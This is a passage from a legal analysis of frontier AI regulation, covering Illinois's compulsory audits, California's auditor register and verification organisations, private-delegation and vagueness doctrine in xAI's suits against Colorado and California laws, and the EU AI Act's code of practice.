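The auditor therefore has to find out whether the developer kept its promises, but not whether the promises were good enough. The law firm Akerman also reads the audit as a check on whether developers adhere to their stated protocols. An auditor would probably report a "material" deviation at Company A, which promised 200 hours of outside testing and arranged 150. Company B, which promised only the testing it judged appropriate, would probably get a clean report for the same 150 hours. Audits make broken promises harder to hide, but they also give developers another reason to promise little.

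The auditor still has to interpret some open-ended words when deciding whether the developer "substantially complied", which deviations are material and whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. It might also find a framework too vague to meet the act's definition, which matches SB 53's, but a detailed framework can still allow a great deal of risk.

The act sets few conditions on who may conduct audits. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but does not need a licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results.

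Auditors get access to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may withhold trade secrets and security information. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who sees the whole record.

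No state body sets the audit criteria. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing, where professional bodies have written detailed standards on planning, evidence and independence. Those standards can help an auditor collect evidence properly, but they don't cover how to judge whether a company has secured its model weights. The auditor will have to work that out, probably in discussion with the developer.

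A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The act has no penalty for a careless auditor. A critical audit report does not trigger a penalty by itself, because the attorney general must still sue and persuade a judge that the developer broke the law.

### California's register and its verification organisations

AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire them. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the Government Operations Agency. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would cover a check of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but SB 53 does not require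 such a check.

Registered auditors must name the standards they use and follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. They may not audit systems they helped to build, or staff an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lifts that ban once the person's part in the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

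The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. It can also adopt regulations, including professional standards on independence and competence, through California's ordinary rulemaking procedure. These powers let the agency regulate how auditors behave, but the law does not direct it to decide how safe a frontier model should be.

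SB 813 creates a more select group, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop criteria for designating auditors that are expert in assessing AI risks. Under the final text (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides which applicants qualify. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Nobody has to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

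| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with duties on frameworks and disclosure | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model |
| Who qualifies | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | A registered auditor | An auditor the agency designates |
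| Who pays | The developer | Usually the audited company | Usually the assessed company |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | The audited company | No rule on publication |
| Who sets the criteria | No state body | Industry bodies, with possible state rules on professional conduct | The organisation proposes methods and the agency reviews its application |

Illinois's compulsory audits are narrow in scope. A designated organisation in California may come closer to judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but a developer with weak precautions can decline to hire one because California's audits are voluntary.

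### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records. McNerney replaced the text in 2025 with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The attorney general would have designated each body for three years, after reviewing its plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that escape control. If a certified model injured someone, its developer could have defeated a lawsuit by proving that the model was certified (an affirmative defence).

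| Version of SB 813 | Who would choose the private bodies | Effect of their approval in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney general | Affirmative defence |
| Amended version, 2025 | Attorney general, under regulations | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None specified |
| June 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, with criteria from a new commission | None specified |
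| Final law | Government Operations Agency | "Relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

A rebuttable presumption is weaker than an affirmative defence because the injured person can overcome it with evidence. A person suing for negligence must already prove carelessness, so the presumption's value to developers would have depended on how much evidence a court required to rebut it. The amended version would also have required the attorney general to set minimum requirements for the private bodies' plans and to write rules on those bodies' conflicts of interest.

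By January 2026, amendments had removed the presumption from the bill and added a state commission, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes. The June version would have had a seven-member commission write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced standards would have covered, among other things, whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose and the likely harms. A public body would then have had to address acceptable risk, although its standards would not have created liability on their own.

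According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the seven-member commission could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI, and that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's rulemaking procedure. The committee suggested adding working groups and a link to that procedure. Legislators kept the working groups but dropped the commission and its two sets of standards.

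The final wording on lawsuits resembles SB 1047's, which would have made a developer's protocol and testing "relevant but not conclusive" evidence of reasonable care. A judge or jury can give a good audit some weight and still find the developer careless. The audit must follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but existing standards appear in the law mainly as something for the agency to consider when it designates organisations, so a court may have to decide which standards qualify.

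### The argument for private governance

The first version of SB 813 to address AI closely resembled a proposal by Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggested that government license private bodies to write safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

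Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier proposed a more compulsory scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Government would set the outcomes it wants and require companies to buy regulatory services from a licensed private regulator. These regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes. Government would supervise them and could withdraw their licences.

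Both proposals respond to Schuett and colleagues' concern that public regulators often lack expertise and information. A private body can pay higher salaries and change its methods without waiting for a legislature. Several bodies can also try different methods at once, which is useful when nobody knows which tests work. Hadfield and Clark would leave the political choice of goals to government. Ball's plan gives private bodies more influence over that choice because they write the standards.

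An auditor that depends on the company it audits has a conflict of interest. It may go easy on the company to keep the contract, and a developer that can choose between auditors may pick the most lenient. The few companies large enough to need a frontier audit would each provide a large share of an auditor's income. The Assembly committee quotes a letter in which business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", so Illinois developers may also have few auditors to choose from.

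A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this conflict can ruin an audit system. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines environmental auditors whom factories chose and paid. These auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, although the true level was usually higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution. Repeat checks would be harder to arrange for AI, because smoke is far easier to measure than the risk of a frontier model.

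Ball's main safeguard is the government's power to revoke a private body's licence if, for example, it ignores violations. A developer would also lose its protection if it behaved recklessly or deceitfully. These threats work only if the government can recognise a poor audit, which requires some of the expertise it relies on private bodies to provide. Hadfield and Clark would judge private regulators by results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare. It is much less useful for catastrophes, because lax and strict regulators may have equally clean records until the first disaster.

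Illinois bans financial interests and fees that depend on results, but it does not license auditors or assign them to developers. California can remove an auditor from its register or withdraw a designation, though companies still choose their own auditors. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic, which supported SB 315, suggested that government or a pooled fund pay evaluators so that they do not depend on any one developer. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes this proposal, which is closer to the Gujarat experiment than either state's rules are. Neither state has adopted it.

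### From coal mines to racehorses

Federal courts limit how much public power Congress may give to private bodies. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), which concerned a federal law that let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half the miners jointly set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the majority could impose its terms on competitors whose interests might conflict with its own.

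Congress rewrote the law so that boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards were subordinate to the commission. Private bodies may therefore help a federal agency if the agency keeps control.

Lawsuits over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 have tested how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. The act lets a private nonprofit authority draft and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the supervision of the Federal Trade Commission. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the act because the commission could not change the authority's policy choices. Congress then gave the commission power to amend the rules, and the Sixth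 Circuit upheld the revised act. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit also accepted the new rulemaking system, but it rejected the authority's enforcement powers, which included investigating and punishing people before the commission reviewed the case.

The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the 2024 decisions of the Fifth and Eighth Circuits and told both courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which it had accepted a private company's role in running a federal telephone subsidy. The courts' disagreement about enforcement matters for AI auditors because a private body can have great power over a company without writing any rules.

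### Why state tests apply

The federal limits on delegation come largely from the US Constitution's grant of legislative power to Congress. That grant does not control how Illinois or California divides its own powers, so a challenge to a state law on these grounds depends mainly on the state's constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process still applies to states. In 1928 the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for elderly poor people by withholding their consent. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a state law that gave a self-interested private party unchecked power over its business.

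The Illinois Supreme Court set out the state's test in *Stofer v. Motor Vehicle Casualty Co.* (1977), which concerned an official's power to write a standard fire insurance policy. The legislature must identify:

- the people and activities that the law may regulate
- the harm it is meant to prevent
- the general means available to prevent that harm

If the law provides for sanctions, the legislature must also supply safeguards such as judicial review. The test was written for public officials, and a court may be stricter when a private company exercises the power.

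In California, the legislature must settle the fundamental policy questions itself and give adequate direction to whoever carries out the policy. In 1953, the state's Supreme Court struck down a system in which a board dominated by dry cleaners set minimum prices for their trade. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the court said that safeguards against abuse matter more than detailed instructions. In *Gerawan Farming v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), it upheld a law under which a mediator could set the terms of a farm's first union contract. The law listed factors for the mediator to consider, and a state board and the courts could review the result.

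### A report and a certificate

An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 reports findings but cannot fine a developer or stop a release. A court might decide that this role involves no delegation of public power. If the court applied the *Stofer* test, the act would probably pass easily because it regulates large frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk by numbers of casualties and dollars of damage, and provides for audits, disclosure and civil penalties. The attorney general has to sue to collect the penalty for skipping an audit. The emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but only after notice and a hearing.

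A developer's best argument would probably fail too. It would be that the legislature left unnamed private groups to write the "best practices", which may change at any time. But the phrase governs the auditor's working methods and does not create a new safety duty for the developer. California's final version of SB 813 is also fairly safe, because a developer can ignore the designated organisations and a court can disagree with their audits. The engineers from competing companies only advise the agency, whereas the coal producers of 1936 could bind their rivals.

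If Illinois banned the release of any frontier model without an auditor's certificate that its risk was "acceptable", the statute would still name the companies, the harm and the means, so it would meet much of the *Stofer* test. But refusing a certificate could cost a developer far more than SB 315's penalties, so a court would probably want a way to appeal against the refusal and a public body with the power to overrule the auditor. The same law would have another problem in California, because the legislature would have let a private firm decide how much catastrophic risk the public should accept, which is a fundamental policy question.

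SB 813's first AI version would have raised that problem in a different form. Its certificate could have ended an injured person's lawsuit, though a developer could have released a model without one. Supporters could have replied that the legislature may itself limit tort liability, and that states often attach legal consequences to private accreditation of hospitals and universities, for example. The attorney general would have designated the certifying bodies, which would have been some safeguard. But the digest of that version lists no minimum requirements for their plans, and an injured person would have had little chance to contest a certificate before it defeated the claim. The later presumption was easier to defend because a judge or jury could still have found the developer careless.

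Developers are the most likely to challenge a compulsory certificate, since it could stop them from releasing a model. If a certificate shields developers, injured people would have a reason to raise the private delegation argument, and they could raise it in the same lawsuit where the developer relies on the certificate.

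## The vagueness suit against Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, not catastrophic risk from frontier models. It matters here because it combined a duty of reasonable care with rulemaking power for the state's attorney general, whereas SB 1047 had only the duty and New York's amended RAISE Act has only a version of the power. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the Colorado act, arguing in part that it was unconstitutionally vague. Colorado replaced the act five weeks later, before any judge had considered that claim.

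### What the act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classed an AI system as "high-risk" if it made, or was a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. Such decisions concerned education, jobs, loans, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers of these systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", and businesses that used the systems had a similar duty. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a protected trait such as race, age or disability.

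In a suit by the attorney general, the court would have presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it had complied with "this section" and any rules the attorney general had issued. An early version of California's SB 813 offered a similar presumption to developers with a private certificate, whereas Colorado's depended on following public requirements. Read literally, Colorado's presumption was circular, because "this section" included the duty of care itself. A court would probably have taken the phrase to mean the section's more specific duties, which were mostly about documents. For example, a developer had to tell its customers how it had tested a system for discrimination, and report any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

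Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). Colorado's consumer protection law counts violations separately for each consumer or transaction, so unlawfully screening 1,000 job applicants could in theory have led to penalties of $20 million.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024, and the legislature later delayed its start until 30 June 2026. The attorney general had the power to explain the duty, but rulemaking had not begun by May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

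### What xAI found unclear

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the case of *X.AI v. Weiser* on 9 April 2026, with Attorney General Philip Weiser as the defendant. Much of the complaint is about free speech. xAI argued that the act would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views, particularly on race. It also brought claims about interstate commerce and equal protection.

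In its vagueness claim, xAI argued that the act did not adequately define "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", and left the attorney general to decide what they meant through later rules. It also called "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" undefined and uncertain. The attorney general could write the rules and was the only official who could enforce them, so xAI feared that he might use the act against political opponents.

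The act had a real gap in its exemption for systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". It did not specify which historical discrimination counted, and a company that wanted to use the exemption would have needed to know. xAI asked whether the phrase covered the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century.

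xAI's other objections were weaker. The act did define the first two terms, and the definition of algorithmic discrimination covered only treatment or impact that was "unlawful", so a court could have drawn on existing discrimination law. xAI also asked whether one consumer's complaint might be a "credible report" that would oblige a developer to notify the attorney general, although the act counted only reports from businesses using the system.

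xAI's argument about "high-risk" systems also conflicted with its argument that it had a right to sue. To show that the act would affect it, xAI asserted that Grok was a high-risk system as the act defined the term. It could hardly claim at the same time that nobody could tell what the term meant. xAI's main complaint about the definition was that it covered virtually every use of AI, but a law can be very broad without being vague.

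### A pause that both sides wanted

The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and the state did not oppose the move. This was the first time the Trump administration had gone to court to limit state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department's own complaint alleged an equal protection violation, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, so it added little to the argument about vagueness.

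Weiser never answered that argument in court. His formal answer was due on 12 June, but on 24 April he and xAI jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines and enforcement of the act. He had little political reason to defend the act. In August 2025 he had called it "really problematic" and said it needed fixing. His office stated that it would neither write rules nor enforce the act until the legislative session and any resulting rulemaking were over. A defence could have relied on the act's definitions, its presumption of reasonable care and his power to clarify the duty.

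Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on 27 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces his order. Its terms depend on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law while the lawsuit continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on the request.

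Chung wrote that the pause would not harm people outside the case. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, disagreed, complaining that Colorado officials had once again delayed protecting residents from real harms, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The job applicants and borrowers the act was meant to protect had no part in the agreement.

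Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May (Holland & Knight, 2026). The act "repeals and reenacts" the 2024 provisions with new requirements (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes these as transparency and documentation duties and consumer rights that apply when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it. The attorney general scheduled a 26 October hearing on proposed rules (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026).

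Chung's order also covers the replacement law. If the attorney general adopts final rules on 15 December 2026, for example, xAI has until 12 January 2027 to ask for an injunction. If the court refuses on 1 March, the attorney general can pursue only violations that occur after 15 March, ten weeks after the law takes effect.

No court has decided whether SB 24-205 was too vague, and probably none will. By mid-November 2026 the docket listed no request for an injunction and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. To continue the suit, xAI would have to challenge the new law's wording, perhaps the phrase "materially influence", instead of terms the legislature has repealed.

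### Fair notice and restraint on enforcers

A law is void for vagueness if it fails to give fair notice of what it prohibits or leaves its enforcers free to punish whomever they like. How clear it must be depends on what it regulates. In the leading case, *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's ordinance requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, before the village had enforced it. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance. It explained that business regulation faces a looser test because companies can be expected to read the relevant laws before they act and may be able to ask officials what those laws mean. Courts also tolerate more vagueness if the penalties are civil and less if the law threatens free speech.

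*Hoffman Estates* undermines xAI's claim that the attorney general's rulemaking power made the act more vague. The Court noted that the village could adopt regulations to narrow its ordinance, and that regulations are often enough to clarify an uncertain standard in laws that regulate business. xAI's claim is stronger if the attorney general never issues rules. Even then, Weiser would have had to persuade a judge that a developer had been careless.

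xAI had a better chance of winning if the court accepted that training Grok was a form of expression, because the stricter test for speech would then apply. A judge who saw the act mainly as a regulation of hiring and lending tools would probably have applied the looser one.

A facial challenge, which attacks a whole law, is much harder to win than a challenge to the law's use against one company. In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court required a business to show that a law was vague in all its applications, unless the law affected constitutionally protected conduct such as speech. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), a criminal case, the Court held that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some conduct. The Court has not settled how far that ruling helps businesses that face only civil penalties.

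Justice Neil Gorsuch linked vagueness to delegation in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a lawful permanent resident with two burglary convictions, under a law about crimes that by their nature involve a "substantial risk" of physical force. The Court struck down that part of the law by five votes to four. Gorsuch agreed with the result and wrote separately that a vague law lets legislators hand their work to judges, who must make up the law's content when they decide cases, and to police and prosecutors, who shape it when they choose whom to pursue. His argument supports Tuli's view that the vagueness and nondelegation doctrines address overlapping harms.

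Gorsuch also questioned why courts should apply a looser vagueness test to civil laws when civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. A company facing a $20 million penalty under Colorado's act might have raised the same question. But no other justice joined his opinion, and his argument about legislative power rested on the federal separation of powers, which does not bind Colorado. That argument would therefore have had less force in *X.AI v. Weiser* than the due process requirement of fair notice.

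### The challenge to California's training-data law

In *X.AI v. Bonta*, filed in California in December 2025, xAI claimed that the state's AB 2013 is too vague. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of the data they used, covering twelve topics that include the sources of the datasets, their size and whether they contain personal information. In a provisional ruling on the claim on 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

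Bernal thought the law was probably not too vague. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces his reasoning. He accepted that "high-level summary" was "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the list of topics made it much clearer. xAI argued that it could not know what else to publish because the list was not exhaustive. Bernal replied that a law can be clear enough without any list of factors. He also noted that xAI claimed not to understand the word "dataset" but used it easily throughout its own complaint.

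The ruling suggests that a few concrete requirements can save a vague phrase from a vagueness challenge. Colorado's documentation duties might have helped its act in the same way, although they were clearer about what a developer had to disclose than about how carefully it had to prevent discrimination. Bernal decided only whether xAI was likely to win, and he left some questions for later evidence, such as whether the law treats "training" data differently from "development" data.

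xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It argued that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. xAI filed its opening brief on 15 May and California's response was due on 15 July, as CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* records. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet.

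The appeal's free-speech argument could affect frontier AI law more than its vagueness argument. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling on compelled speech could threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whereas a ruling on vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. The Ninth Circuit's decision would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but they might find its reasoning persuasive. Legislators have made their laws less open to vagueness challenges, but more open to First Amendment challenges, by requiring documents from developers instead of reasonable care.

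### A duty to prevent catastrophic harm

Suppose a state required frontier developers to use "reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm", with civil penalties for violations, and a developer asked a federal court to strike the duty down before anyone had enforced it. The challenge would probably fail because the duty would regulate large companies that can afford legal advice, and courts already apply the reasonable care standard in negligence cases.

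The Supreme Court has accepted similar wording even in criminal law. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it rejected a vagueness challenge to criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person's fate often depends on estimating a matter of degree the same way a jury later will.

*Johnson* also helps the state, although the Court struck down the law in that case because it required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A developer's tests, security measures and release decisions are actual conduct. A challenger could reply that the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is just as imaginary as the ordinary version of a crime.

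The developer's best precedent might be *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921). Congress had made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, and the Court struck down the ban because it set no fixed standard of guilt. A developer could argue that there is no agreed level of acceptable AI risk either. But the grocer faced a possible prison sentence, and a frontier law could give developers more guidance than the price law gave grocers. It could define catastrophic harm in deaths and dollars, as SB 53 does, and list factors for the court to consider, as SB 1047 did.

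Small changes to the imagined duty would alter the odds.

| Duty | Sanction | Chance that a facial vagueness challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Civil penalty | Very low |
| Reasonable care to prevent "catastrophic harm", without a definition | Civil penalty | Low |
| Reasonable care to prevent "catastrophic harm", without a definition | Prison | Moderate |
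| Reasonable care to prevent "harmful" answers | Civil penalty | Highest of the four, if the court treats a model's answers as speech |

These estimates assume the court follows *Hoffman Estates*. If more justices came to share Gorsuch's doubts about the looser test for civil laws, the chances in the first two rows would rise.

A developer would have a better argument if the state penalised it under an interpretation that nobody could have expected. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that broadcasters had violated its indecency policy by airing brief swearing and nudity. The commission had adopted the stricter version of that policy only after the programmes aired, so the broadcasters lacked fair notice. The Court left the policy in place.

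Company A's 150 hours of outside testing could raise the same issue. If the attorney general announced after a release that reasonable care had always required 200 hours, a judge might refuse to impose a penalty. Other developers would then know that the state could not penalise them for missing a minimum it had not yet announced, but the judge might not have decided how many hours were enough.

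## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act contains the kind of general duty that California and New York left out of their final frontier laws. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Unlike a developer under SB 53, a provider has to reduce these risks as well as describe how it handles them. The Act does not define how much remaining risk is acceptable.

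### What Article 55 leaves open

The Act uses a computing threshold to decide which models the duty covers. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, according to the law firm Steptoe. This threshold is a tenth of California's. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below it. A provider whose model exceeds it may try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

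The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which *Article 55* relies on, contains no numbers. It includes reasonably foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole" that can spread at scale. In US state laws, harm is instead measured in deaths, injuries and dollars. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category rather than resolving uncertainty about the models it regulates. That flexibility lets the Commission respond to dangers that nobody foresaw in 2024, but a provider cannot tell from the definition how serious a threat to fundamental rights must be to qualify as a systemic risk.

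Article 55 also sets more specific duties to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the model secure. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives examples of how to assess and mitigate risks, including risk-management policies, monitoring after release and measures throughout the model's life. These are all processes, and a provider could carry out every one and still release a model that many people would consider too dangerous.

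### How the code was written

The legislature expected a code of practice to supply the missing detail. *Article 56* of the EU AI Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate such codes. They should cover the types of systemic risk and the "measures, procedures and modalities" for managing them, in proportion to each risk's severity and probability. Article 56 does not require a code to specify how much risk is acceptable.

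The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the code's *Statement from the Chairs and Vice-Chairs*. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, among the chairs of the safety and security chapter. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the proposal to start with broad principles, and Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's defence of SB 53.

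The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) by the law firm Freshfields. The Act's deadline for the code had been 2 May.

Companies, academics and civil society groups could comment on the drafts, but not on equal terms. Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite all providers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas civil society organisations "may support the process". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of several AI governance regimes, notes criticism that the drafting favoured industry access over civil society participation. Providers had information the drafters needed, but they also stood to benefit from a lenient text.

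### One risk through the code's steps

Providers that sign the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The legislature had mentioned similar dangers in the Act's preamble, but the experts who drafted the code made assessing them compulsory for signatories. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

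The provider then writes scenarios describing who might misuse the model and how. A provider that imagines only untrained individuals will look for different abilities in the model than one that imagines a group with a trained biologist. Next, the provider tests the model. The code requires rigorous methods and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators, but it largely leaves the choice of tests to the provider.

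The provider's most important choice is which results to accept. It must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on the model's capabilities, and explain which tiers are acceptable and why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They must decide in advance, which makes it harder to relax the limit when a release is near.

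For example, two providers might measure how much their models help beginners with harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. Beginners complete 10 percent of the tasks without a model and 25 percent with either provider's model, an improvement of 15 percentage points. Provider A decided in advance that an improvement of 10 points would require stronger safeguards before release, while Provider B set its limit at 20. Provider A therefore has to strengthen its safeguards before release, and Provider B does not. Both may have followed the code, provided that each justified its limit and left a margin for error in its tests.

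Provider A chooses its safeguards too. The code's examples include filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and giving access in stages, according to the law firm BCLP. The provider then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, a signatory must not release the model.

Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the code sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report with its analysis and reasons. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the provider can release the model without waiting for a reply. But the office can later question the provider, test the model itself and reject the provider's reasoning.

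| Choice | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks | Legislature |
| Which models the duty covers | Legislature, with changes and designations by the Commission |
| Signatories must examine biological weapons | Experts who drafted the code |
| Which scenarios and tests to use | Provider, usually with outside evaluators |
| How much help with a weapon is too much | Provider |
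| Whether safeguards are sufficient for release | Provider |
| Whether the provider's judgement was adequate | AI Office, then the EU courts |

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for providers' frameworks, based mainly on the code. The template has sample language and placeholders, and includes a section on deciding which risks to accept. METR notes that it does not necessarily reflect its view of an ideal framework, but if many providers copy the template, METR's wording could become an industry norm that no public body chose.

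### Who signed, and Meta's objection

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first signatories, as Hadfield and Clark note. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It supported that chapter's aim but objected that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act.

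The legislature asked for a code because Article 55 of the Act lacked detail, so the code's greater detail does not by itself show that the drafters exceeded their task. Article 55 requires a provider to report serious incidents without undue delay, while the code sets deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health. The Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing", while the code normally calls for outside evaluators as well as internal tests.

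Meta's better argument is that the voluntary code could still impose requirements on companies that refuse to sign it, if the AI Office treats it as the minimum for everyone. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, says the AI Office's first questions to companies suggest that it expects them to sign the code or comply with "its three chapters another way". If he is right, a provider that doesn't sign can choose different methods but may still have to match the code's results.

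### The effect of following or ignoring the code

Signing the code makes it easier for a provider to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the European Commission may still disagree that the provider complies. The code's objectives, which the Commission published with the text, state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until European harmonised standards exist. Private standards organisations write those standards at the Commission's request, and the Act reserves the phrase "presumption of conformity" for them, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses it for adherence to the code.

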